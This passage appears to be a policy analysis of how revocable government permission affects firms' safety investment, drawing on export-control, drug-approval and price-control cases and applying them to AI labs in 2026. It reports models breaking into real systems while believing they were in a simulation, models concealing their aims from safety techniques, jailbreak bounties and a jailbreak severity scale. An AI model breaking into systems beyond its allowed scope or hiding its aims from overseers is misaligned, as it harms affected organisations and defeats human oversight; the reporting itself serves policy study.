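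Huawei also relied more on chips it designed itself. Its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, began making more of its chips for 5G base stations in late 2019, according to TechCentral's *Huawei outhustles Trump by stockpiling 5G chips* (2020). But these chips still depended on American technology, because TSMC made them with American equipment. In May 2020 Commerce extended its controls to foreign factories that used such equipment, which in effect stopped production of Huawei's designs. The company was left with its stockpile, which TechCentral reported would supply Chinese 5G networks through at least 2021.

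Software was easier to replace than advanced chips. Huawei launched its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019, after Google restricted the company's access to Android services. In 2023, more than four years after the listing, it sold a phone with an advanced processor made in China by the chipmaker SMIC.

These hedges reduced the damage but were expensive. Huawei blamed the American controls for $12 billion of lost revenue in 2019 (Barrett, *Huawei blames U.S. ban for $12 billion in lost revenue last year*, 2020), though its total revenue still grew by 19.1%. Growth fell to 3.8% in 2020, and revenue in the last quarter was 11% lower than a year earlier (Fortune, 2021). The pandemic may explain part of the slowdown. Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, in late 2020.

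On 24 November 2026 a federal jury convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries of violating sanctions on Iran, lying to banks, money laundering and stealing trade secrets (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations*, 2026). Commerce had cited criminal charges against Huawei when it listed the company seven and a half years earlier. If officials had waited for a verdict, they would have left Huawei's supplies untouched all that time, which is the usual argument for letting them act on suspicion. But Huawei also had the years between the listing and the verdict to make itself harder to punish.

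### Nvidia and the H20 chip

Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for running AI models, to stay within limits on exports to China that the US Commerce Department published in 2023. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 there anyway, though it had not accused the company of breaking any rule. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments, because few customers elsewhere wanted a chip weaker than its other products.

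Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the restriction, and in July the company said officials had assured it that it would get licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay 15% of its revenue from the Chinese sales in return.

This looks more like a hold-up than anything in the other two cases. Nvidia had already paid for chips that it couldn't sell elsewhere, so it would have gained from selling them even if the government had taken most of the price. The government asked for far less, but it got a share of the revenue by withdrawing and restoring permission to export, without asking for any change to the chip.

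The restored permission was worth little at first. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia left Chinese sales of it out of its forecasts. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 Commerce published conditions for approving such sales case by case. The government had gone from blocking a weaker chip to permitting a stronger one in eight months, so a company that had paid to design a chip to fit April's rules would have wasted its money by December.

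### Triggers, checks and exit

The table compares what each company could know and do.

| | Did it know what would bring the restriction back, or end it? | Could officials check its conduct? | Could it manage without US permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE after June 2018 | Largely, from a published list of conditions | Yes, through audits and a resident coordinator, though they missed things | No, its main business stopped within weeks |
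| Huawei | No, officials had to agree unanimously that it was no longer a risk | Only partly, because they were judging future risk | Partly, after years of heavy spending |
| Nvidia | No, it had already met the published limits | Yes for the chip's performance, less easily for its final user | It could sell other chips elsewhere, but not the H20 in China |

ZTE spent heavily on compliance and Huawei on hedging, while Nvidia lobbied and agreed to give up a share of its revenue. This roughly fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a firm gains from compliance only if complying lowers its chance of losing permission. But the companies also differed in other ways. Huawei was much larger than ZTE and already designed advanced chips, so it could afford hedges that ZTE couldn't. And ZTE's settlement required it to spend on compliance.

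Since June 2026 Anthropic has faced a threat like ZTE's, because Commerce can restore the controls if the company breaks its commitments. But ZTE's conditions were public, and Commerce could activate the suspended ban only after finding that ZTE had broken one. Anthropic's full commitments are secret, and Commerce can also act if "circumstances change", which leaves the company about as uncertain as Nvidia was. Anthropic's compliance is harder to check too, because no record can establish whether a model is safe in the way that payroll records can show a coordinator whether a manager received a bonus.

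An American lab has less room to leave the US system than Huawei had. It depends on American staff, investors and data centres, and on chips subject to export controls, so it would probably hedge within that system. Its foreign customers can leave more easily. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that companies would have to prepare for part of their technology suddenly becoming unavailable, although he thought the action against Anthropic might be a one-off. If enough customers keep a second supplier ready, a lab will lose more of them during a suspension, and fewer will return afterwards.

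## What happened in the drug industry?

Accelerated approval, a type of American drug licence, ties a company's permission to better testing of its product, which none of the three export cases did. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a drug on early evidence if the company then runs a further trial to confirm that the drug helps patients. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the drug fails the trial or the company never completes it.

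The confirmatory trial resembles safety investment. It is expensive, the company can't recover the money, and a bad result may end the sales that pay for it. The trial mainly tests whether a drug works, not whether it is dangerous, but patients who take an ineffective cancer drug still suffer its side effects and may miss a better treatment.

### How accelerated approval works

The FDA normally wants evidence that a drug improves how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live. In 1992, during the HIV epidemic, it began to accept weaker evidence for drugs against serious diseases with few treatments. Under this "accelerated approval", a company can rely on a "surrogate endpoint", a measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. Cancer drugs now receive 85% of accelerated approvals, according to Fortune (2024).

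Early access has helped many patients. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that it gave 911,000 cancer patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. But some drugs that shrink tumours don't prolong life, so the programme will always let some failures through. Its value depends partly on how quickly companies discover the failures and stop selling them.

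Approval weakens a company's incentive to finish the trial quickly. Before approval, a delay in getting good evidence also delays sales, but afterwards the company can sell the drug while the trial continues. Recruiting patients can also become difficult once they can get the drug outside the trial, especially for rare diseases, according to *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, an analysis by the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research.

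### How often companies finished their trials

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the health department's inspector general, counted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Companies had not yet finished required trials for 104 of them. For 35 of those, at least one trial was past its original completion date, and four had trials between five and nearly 12 years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

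The 35 late trials are about a third of the unfinished ones, but that share understates how often trials run late, because many of the others weren't due yet. A study reported by HCPLive counted only the 100 trials that companies had completed or should have completed by September 2021, and 54 of them were late.

A late trial doesn't prove that a company was stalling, since patients with a rare disease are hard to find. But a company that suspects its drug doesn't work has a reason to delay the trial, and drugs with slow trials do tend to be weaker. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022 and later won full approval.

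| Feature of the drug or trial | Median years to full approval if yes | Median years if no |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming trial under way at accelerated approval | 2.78 | 5.59 |
| Label carried the most serious kind of safety warning | 4.61 | 2.90 |
| Confirming trial showed a high benefit | 2.34 | 3.91 |

Trials of good drugs would finish first even if every company worked equally hard, because a trial can detect a large benefit sooner than a small one. This explains part of the pattern, but Tibau and colleagues still advise doctors to treat a long delay as a warning sign.

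Many drugs also kept their approval without showing that they helped patients live longer or better. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs approved between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 20 had improved survival or quality of life, 19 had not, and seven had no results yet. But the FDA had given full approval to 29 of the 46, so at least nine received it without showing either benefit.

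The FDA sometimes accepts a second surrogate measure, such as a longer time before the cancer grows, because waiting for survival data could take many more years. That may be reasonable for patients who are already doing well on a drug. But a company can then keep its licence without providing the evidence the programme was meant to produce, so it has less reason to pay for a more demanding trial.

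### Makena

Makena was a weekly injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2011, and by 2019 the trial meant to confirm its benefit had found none. The agency proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022, according to MDedge's *FDA withdraws approval of Makena*. The FDA withdrew approval of Makena and eight generic versions on 6 April 2023 (FDA, 2023).

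Fortune (2023) reported that the Swiss company Covis, which then owned Makena, had repeatedly tried to keep selling it while running more studies. The decision to withdraw Makena was harder because it was the only drug approved in the United States to reduce the risk of preterm birth, although it didn't help the women who took it.

Delays like these make the threat of withdrawal much weaker. Suppose a drug will earn its maker $100 million a year for ten years, and a three-year trial would show that it is useless. If the regulator withdraws the drug six months after the trial, the company loses six and a half years of profit, or $650 million. If withdrawal takes four years after the trial, as it did for Makena, the company loses $300 million. If the company also finishes the trial two years late, it loses only $100 million. Finishing late lowers L, the loss in the earlier deterrence condition,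 by $200 million, even though the law still allows the same penalty.

Before the reform, Senator Ron Wyden complained that the FDA had "shied away from using its authority" over late trials. The commissioner, Robert Califf, acknowledged the problem in his reply, which Michigan Public (2022) quotes. Patients and doctors come to rely on a drug after approval, and its maker has money to fight the agency. A government could be reluctant to withdraw a popular AI model for similar reasons.

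The procedure that protected Covis also protects companies whose drugs do work. Covis could present its case in public, question the agency's evidence and respond in writing before the final decision. That decision came two and a half years after the FDA's proposal, whereas Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the Commerce Department's order in June 2026. A long procedure makes a wrongful withdrawal less likely, but it also makes companies less afraid of a justified one.

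### The reform of December 2022

In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. It let the FDA require companies to have a confirmatory trial under way before accelerated approval or within a set time afterwards. It also gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs and made companies report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year.

The FDA then published guidance on what counts as "under way". The company must have started enrolling patients, set a completion date consistent with diligent work, and shown enough progress to make that date believable. According to DiSabatino's *Takeaways From FDA's Updated Confirmatory Trial Guidance*, the draft calls for trials to be "well underway, if not fully enrolled", with full enrolment where recruiting after approval would be particularly difficult. The agency may grant exceptions, but the company has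 to justify them.

Of the two main changes, faster withdrawal makes the threat of revocation more credible. The other, requiring companies to start confirmatory trials early, applies before a drug is approved, so the FDA can enforce it by refusing approval, which is easier than taking a drug away from patients who already use it. Richard Pazdur, who led the agency's cancer centre, said that it had begun to refuse approvals when confirmatory trials weren't far enough along, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*. He also called the withdrawal of another drug, Pepaxto, "arduous".

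A company that starts a confirmatory trial early must spend money before it knows whether it may sell the drug. Suppose a trial costs $100 million, the company must spend $40 million of that before the FDA decides, and the chance of approval is 50%. If the company would abandon the trial after a refusal, the rule raises its expected spending on the trial from $50 million to $70 million. Citeline's *Confirmatory Studies For Rare Diseases Shouldn’t Need To Start Before Accelerated Approval* reports the worry that a blanket rule would hinder work on rare diseases, because companies would have to invest heavily in trials before knowing whether the FDA accepted the surrogate measure used to seek approval.

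A rule that brings costs forward may affect small companies most. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that accelerated approval lets small biotech firms earn revenue sooner, so such a rule could stop some of them from developing a drug. A count of approved drugs would not include the ones they abandoned.

### Whether trials now start and finish sooner

The reform is the best available test of whether a more credible threat makes companies invest more in checking their products, but the results so far are only suggestive. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* found that 10 of the 11 new drugs given accelerated approval in 2023 had confirmatory trials under way or completed when they were approved. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease.

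Most companies were already starting the trial early, at least for cancer drugs. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* found that the trial had begun by the time of approval in 75% of 133 cases between 1992 and 2022. If each drug in 2023 had the same 75% chance of meeting the test, at least 10 of 11 would have met it about one time in five. The comparison is also uneven, because the 2023 group included drugs for other diseases, whose makers may have started late more often before the reform.

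*Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) compared cancer drugs from 1992–2013 with those from 2014–2024. The median time to full approval fell from 4.3 years to 2.3, and the median time to withdrawal from 9.5 years to 3.2. Most of the second period came before the reform, so we can't tell from these figures what effect it had.

Part of the fall may also come from such studies counting only completed cases. A drug approved in 2022 can be counted in 2024 only if its case was completed within about two years. If half of the drugs approved in 2022 would take two years and half would take six, a study in 2024 would include only the first half and report a typical wait of two years, even though the true average was four.

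A study of the 2013–2017 approvals, described in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, also found faster withdrawals, but the time to full approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. Both studies found that failed drugs were leaving the market sooner before Congress acted, but they differ on whether successful ones were getting full approval sooner. The faster withdrawals are consistent with the inspector general's figures, which show that about 13% of all accelerated approvals had ended in withdrawal by 2022, and that half of those withdrawals had come since January 2021. The FDA and the companies had apparently begun to take failed drugs more seriously before the law changed, perhaps because of the public criticism that led to the change.

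Friends of Cancer Research used a measure that largely avoids the counting problem. For drugs still awaiting a result, it took the completion date the company projected at approval, and found that the projected wait had shortened steadily in recent years. But companies had often missed earlier projected dates. The group also had a stake in the result, since it says Congress echoed changes it proposed in 2020.

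Even a large drop in the wait after approval wouldn't necessarily mean that trials finished earlier. The wait falls by a year if a company starts and finishes its trial a year earlier. It also falls by a year if the company applies for approval a year later so that the trial is under way by then, but in that case the trial finishes on the same date and patients get the drug later. A better test would compare the calendar dates when trials begin and end with those of trials that the law didn't affect.

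The reform could also have only a limited effect on successful cancer drugs, because 79% of the trials in Tibau and colleagues' data were already under way at approval. If the law had made all the others start early, and each had then finished about 2.8 years sooner, the average wait would have fallen by roughly 0.6 years. Other trends could easily hide a change that small, so the lack of a clear effect so far doesn't show that the law failed.

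Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed 15 people, including representatives of drug companies, insurers and patient groups, and reported that the changes to the programme had been well received. The inspector general was less satisfied, and in a January 2025 report quoted by Pharmacy Times (2025) called the confirming trial the agency's "primary guardrail" but said that it had been "limited in execution".

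Companies may also avoid the duty to confirm a drug's benefit by winning regular approval at the start. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, describes a study of 385 approvals for adult cancer drugs from 2006 to 2025, of which only a little over a quarter were accelerated. Many of the rest also relied on surrogate measures but carried no comparable duty. A stricter condition on one licence matters less if officials will grant another on similar evidence, though the study doesn't show that the reform pushed companies towards regular approval.

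### The threat of price controls in 1993

An earlier threat gives clearer evidence of what drug companies do when a government might take some of their future profits. In January 1993 President Clinton put Hillary Clinton in charge of a task force on health care reform, and leaks that spring suggested the plan would control drug prices. By one measure, drug companies' shares fell over 40% relative to the market during the year the task force and the administration prepared the plan. The final proposal, in September, left out price controls but would have used Medicare's buying power to demand discounts. Congress dropped the reform a year later.

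Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, studied how drug companies set prices while the threat of price controls lasted. Merck had promised in 1990 not to raise prices faster than inflation, but no other large company joined it at the time. By March 1993 nine companies had made the pledge, and twelve more followed that year. Their trade association asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce a joint limit, because each company would benefit from preventing price controls even if only the others held down their prices. The department refused in October.

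The companies seem to have coordinated anyway. Ellison and Wolfram looked at the published list prices of 106 leading drugs. In the six months to October 1993, 82 of the 162 price changes were increases of between 4.15% and 4.25%. They found no other six-month period from 1989 to 1996 in which price changes were so concentrated. These increases exceeded consumer price inflation, which had not been above 4.0% since July 1991, but matched the previous year's rise in drug producers' own prices.

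To check whether politics was responsible, the economists looked at which companies joined in. Companies that sold more of their drugs to the elderly had more to fear from the government, because Medicare covers older people. These companies were more likely to raise prices by 4.2% in 1993, although the result was only weakly significant. In 1992, such companies had been more likely to raise prices by more than that. A general slowdown in the drug market wouldn't easily explain this reversal.

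The prices buyers actually paid changed less clearly. For antibiotics, Ellison and Wolfram could also see prices after negotiated discounts. These showed some bunching in the same six months, but their overall spread was almost the same as in the six months before. The companies may have mainly wanted "window dressing", since politicians and journalists could see list prices but not the discounts. Or they may have tried to limit real prices and found this harder to arrange across so many products and buyers.

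Long-lasting patents might have made companies more willing to sacrifice profit now to protect it later, so Ellison and Wolfram measured each company's patience by the average time left on its patents. Companies with longer patents were no more likely to use the 4.2% limit, but they increased their political donations more. The correlation was 0.80, though much of it may come from Amgen, which had by far the longest patents and the largest increase. The donations suggest that patient companies may defend their future profits through politics instead of better conduct.

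Companies also cut back on research while they were restraining their list prices. Golec, Hegde and Vernon (2009), in *Pharmaceutical R&D Spending and Threats of Price Regulation*, compared how each company's shares reacted to news about the Clinton plan with later changes in its research spending that past behaviour would not have predicted. Companies whose shares fell more also cut research more. The economists estimated that the plan reduced research spending by at least about $1 billion, although it never became law.

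The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Pharmaceutical Stock Price Reactions to Price Constraint Threats and Firm-Level R&D Spending* (Golec, Hegde and Vernon, 2005), an earlier version of the study, put the loss at $1.6 billion and also called that figure conservative. Share prices reflect everything investors know, so a company whose shares fell on those days might have cut research for a related reason, such as growing pressure from private insurers. But the timing fits Ellison and Wolfram's data on 15 companies, whose research spending slowed more sharply than their sales around the time of the reform debate.

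According to the earlier version, the cuts could have been much larger if many small companies had not raised money just before the plan appeared. That money may have served as a hedge that protected their long-term research.

The two studies show how the same threat can both discipline companies and reduce their long-term investment. Holding down list prices was immediately visible to voters and might have persuaded Congress to leave the industry alone. Research into new drugs offered no such protection, and it would be profitable only if the government allowed high enough prices years later. For the same reasons, an AI lab under a similar threat might pay for visible filters and cut long-term alignment research.

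The comparison is limited because price controls would have directly reduced the reward for drug research. Revoking a license wouldn't remove the reward for some alignment research, such as work that helps a lab control models it uses only internally. Alignment research, unlike drug research, may also bring in no sales, so a lab short of money might cut it sooner.

### How drugs differ from AI models

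A drug company knows roughly what it has to prove. It agrees on a trial and a completion date with the FDA, which publishes guidance on the measurements and trial designs it will accept. AI labs have no such published guidance. There is also no agreed trial that would confirm that a model is safe, whereas counting deaths in two groups of patients can show whether a drug prolongs life.

A successful trial also moves the drug company from probation to full approval, so it no longer has to confirm the benefit it claimed. Anthropic has no published way to earn a similar release, so completing good safety research brings it less than a good trial brings a drug company.

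Patents then give the company a reason to wait. In 1993 the average company in Ellison and Wolfram's data had almost six years left on its typical patent, and some had more than ten. A cancer drug takes a median of about three years to move from accelerated to full approval, which often leaves years of protected sales afterwards. If an AI model earns most of its money within nine months, a three-year trial would end long after the lab had stopped selling it. A requirement to run confirmatory trials on AI models would have to produce results much faster or cover several generations of models.

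The FDA has also spent decades building a reputation that doctors and insurers rely on when they decide whether to prescribe or cover a drug, so outsiders can punish the agency for a weak decision. In 2021 it granted accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug with doubtful benefits. Three of its advisers resigned, and two congressional committees investigated. Such controversies have led insurers, including the agency that runs Medicare, to restrict what they pay for (USC Schaeffer Center, 2025). A company that sells a drug on weak evidence may therefore lose customers even if the FDA never withdraws it.

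Officials who review AI models have no such record to protect yet, and their reasons are mostly secret. A customer can't tell whether a model's release reflects careful testing, a political bargain or a lack of time. Approval is then weaker evidence of safety, so a lab gains less from doing the work that would justify approval.

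## What have the AI labs done since June 2026?

Since June the labs have done more to satisfy officials who worry about cyberattacks. It is much harder to tell whether they have also put more into long-term alignment research, because no lab appears to have published comparable figures from before and after the June order for its safety staff, spending or computing power. Most of the evidence is about Anthropic, which publishes a lot about its safety work and is the only lab whose models the Commerce Department has restricted.

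### The new filter and a scale for jailbreaks

The filter that Anthropic trained during the suspension is the clearest response to the threat, but it is uncertain how much it improved safety. Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration attack that Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5. If so, an attacker stopped by the filter can get the same help elsewhere, and the filter mainly helped the company regain its permission and blocked more harmless coding requests. If officials knew of something worse that they haven't published, the filter may have prevented real harm.

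Anthropic also invited outside researchers to report jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and said it was creating a team to monitor the reports around the clock. These steps make the lab more likely to hear about the next flaw before the White House does.

Anthropic then worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It scores four things: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may use their judgement to raise the level but not to lower it. In one example, a technique that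 got a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it then, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

The companies are in effect offering officials the criteria that the government hasn't published. The offer also serves their own interests. The scale gives a zero to any jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do, whatever its other scores. On Anthropic's account of the facts, Amazon's discovery would have rated zero, and Commerce would have had no reason to act. The scale is somewhat more credible because Amazon, which had reported the flaw, helped draft it.

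### Early notice and staged releases

Anthropic described its commitments on future models as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and said it had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. It didn't say which commitments were new, so the list doesn't show how much the suspension added.

OpenAI's early notice to officials also began before the suspension. It had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for a month when it launched the model on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company had thought it might have to stagger the release, but it hadn't expected the government to approve each customer and limit the first group to about 20.

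OpenAI gave a commercial reason for agreeing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, The Information reported. In a public post quoted by Fortune (2026), the company called the preview a "short-term step" towards broader availability. OpenAI gave up about two weeks of general sales, as one would expect from a lab that values its permission. Anthropic's treatment two weeks earlier probably made OpenAI more willing to agree, though this is an inference.

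The company complied with the reviews but objected to them. It wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including "cyber defenders and global partners", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. The objection concerns safety as well as sales, since a delay that keeps a model from attackers also keeps it from most defenders. A White House official told Axios in July that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

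Labs were restricting their strongest cyber models before the government asked them to. Anthropic did so with Mythos in April, and on 7 May OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted security teams, as Machine Herald (2026) reported. Since then, the choice of customers seems to have shifted from the labs to the government. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story from July, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future limited releases. The White House denied that it approves releases, but the index of withheld messages to labs shows that officials kept clearing partners until at least mid-September.

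A staged release counts as safety investment if testers can find problems during the delay and the lab then fixes them. OpenAI described the preview as a period of additional testing, but there is little public evidence of what the testers found, so the benefit of the documented two-week delay is unknown.

Other companies may object more than they admit, so the shortage of public complaints is poor evidence that the labs are content. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), summarising a Politico story, reports that industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. An adviser to several large labs said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells".

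### Work that officials can't easily check

Some of Anthropic's less visible safety work grew after June. In July the company searched about 141,000 records of its models' cybersecurity tests. It found three cases in which a model had been told it was in a closed simulation but was actually connected to the internet, and had broken into other organisations' systems. The search missed some records, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the wider search found nothing else as serious.

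The disclosure is also evidence against the prediction that a lab under threat will hide its models' faults. Anthropic published the first three cases on 30 July, a month after Commerce lifted the controls, even though officials particularly fear models that break into real systems. But it had to warn the affected organisations, so the news might have come out anyway. The incidents themselves also explain the search better than the threat of revocation does.

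Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the company's own rating of the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A lab that cared only about appearances would have been reluctant to do this. But Anthropic had published a similar report in February, so the practice began before the order.

Outsiders have also been able to check more of Anthropic's work. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, provides the best evidence of this. For its evaluation of Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 difficult software tasks and received little extra information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and ten working days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. By November, METR had seen extensive internal data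 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before the assessment was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

This is a real change, though Anthropic had begun to open its work to reviewers before June. METR (2026) published a review of part of the February risk report on 8 May. Wider access lets outsiders see existing research more clearly, but it doesn't show that the company is doing more research.

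METR's conclusions give less support to the theory that the threat has made models safer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and they gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review but removed nothing.

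A risk that is low because models are limited will rise as the models improve, unless safeguards and alignment improve too. METR's November assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

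This evidence is a weak test of how the June order affected alignment research, because the risk report covers the period up to 15 July, two weeks after the controls ended. By then, any research that a lab began to fund because of the suspension would barely have started, and any research that it cut would still have been affecting its models.

The only published staffing figure of much use is that Anthropic doubled its cyber safeguards team. The company gave no headcount, and the team grew before Fable 5 launched, so the June order can't have caused the growth. But Anthropic had been working with the government since about late April on what became the June executive order, and may have expected closer scrutiny.

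Headcounts may also become less informative. Anthropic told potential investors in its share prospectus that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A lab could then do more safety research with the same staff, or do it less reliably. Anthropic also warned that its models had got better at concealing their aims from some safety techniques, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline".

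Anthropic has not promised to delay its models on its own. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will adopt its other proposals for "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does. This fits the prediction that a lab in a race won't slow down alone.

### Whether the labs have hurried

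Anthropic does not appear to have sped up its releases, as labs might if they feared losing their permission soon. It announced the first Mythos model on 7 April and launched Mythos 5 nine weeks later, on 9 June. The next two versions followed on 1 September, 12 weeks later, and on 9 November, ten weeks after that. If anything the gaps grew slightly, but three gaps are far too few to establish a trend, and some versions were bigger steps than others.

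Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said in late June that the government's actions had caused "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". That was a fair description of the two weeks when Anthropic's best models were off the market and only about 20 partners could use OpenAI's. The near-moratorium ended when OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July.

One decision does show how a lab trades safety work against time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad filter for biology questions, which blocked many legitimate ones, and spent the following weeks making it more precise. Anthropic said that improving the filter first would have delayed the model "by weeks or months". The broad filter may have been just as safe, but it made the model less useful to biologists. Anthropic made this choice before Commerce intervened, however, so ordinary commercial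 pressure is enough to explain it.

Labs do keep strong models for internal use, as a lab might to avoid needing permission. In mid-July, Anthropic's most capable model was the unreleased "Model 2" described in the risk report, which was slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5. However, labs have always used new models before the public could. METR (2026) had recorded its observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, 47 days before the release. The government's 30 days of early access could account for part of that gap, but normal testing and training could also take that long. There is no comparable data from before June to show whether labs now keep models internal for longer.

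### Computing power, lobbying and customers

By early November, Anthropic had signed purchase agreements and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 13 times its annual sales at the third quarter's rate. A lab that expected to lose its permission would avoid such long commitments. Anthropic either thinks a long ban is unlikely or thinks falling behind its competitors would be worse.

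It also spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing power rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract. Short rentals can limit sunk costs, but a simpler explanation is that the company needed more machines because its sales had grown twelvefold in a year. There is no evidence that any lab has moved capacity abroad because of the June order.

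There is also little evidence on lobbying. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has supported political groups and expects to continue. Showing that the order increased lobbying would require several labs' spending totals from before and after June.

Customers have talked about hedging more openly than labs have. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said after the order that it is "never a good idea to have one option", as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The research firm Gartner noted that no government had cut off an AI model already in use by customers before, and warned that it would probably happen again. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought Chinese open models would be an attractive backup for some purposes. The Pentagon said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds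 of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune, but the move followed its own dispute with the company that began months earlier.

So far the effect on sales is hard to see. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, which included the suspension, and $17.0 billion in the third. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to stronger competition from OpenAI and to customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models. He also mentions Anthropic's practice of keeping Fable users' data, introduced to investigate attacks, so a safety measure may have reduced its sales. Customers may still be hedging, since a company can spend more with Anthropic while keeping a second supplier ready. Anthropic would find out how many had done so only during another suspension.

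### What investors made of the threat

In its prospectus, Anthropic described the June restrictions and warned investors of similar actions in future, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story. It also wrote that its positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", and that it might face enforcement that similar rivals would not.

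Companies list nearly every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks another order is. The second warning is still unusual. If speaking up for safety makes a lab more likely to lose its permission, the threat of losing it discourages some of the behaviour it is meant to promote.

The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to measure how the suspension affected Anthropic's prospects. Its *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares estimates made before, during and after the order. The valuation is for 90 days after the company's shares began trading, and the forecaster gave it a 10% chance of falling below the low end.

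| FutureSearch's estimate | Before the order | During the suspension | After Commerce lifted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median valuation | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Low end of valuation | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |
| Median date of share offering | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | November 2026 |
| Late end of date range | May 2027 | April 2028 | 2027 |

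The median rose slightly for an unrelated reason, the high price of SpaceX's shares when it went public. The order mainly affected the low end, which fell by $123 billion and recovered about three-quarters of that when the controls ended. FutureSearch expected some of the damage to remain because investors now knew that the government could switch off the company's best product.

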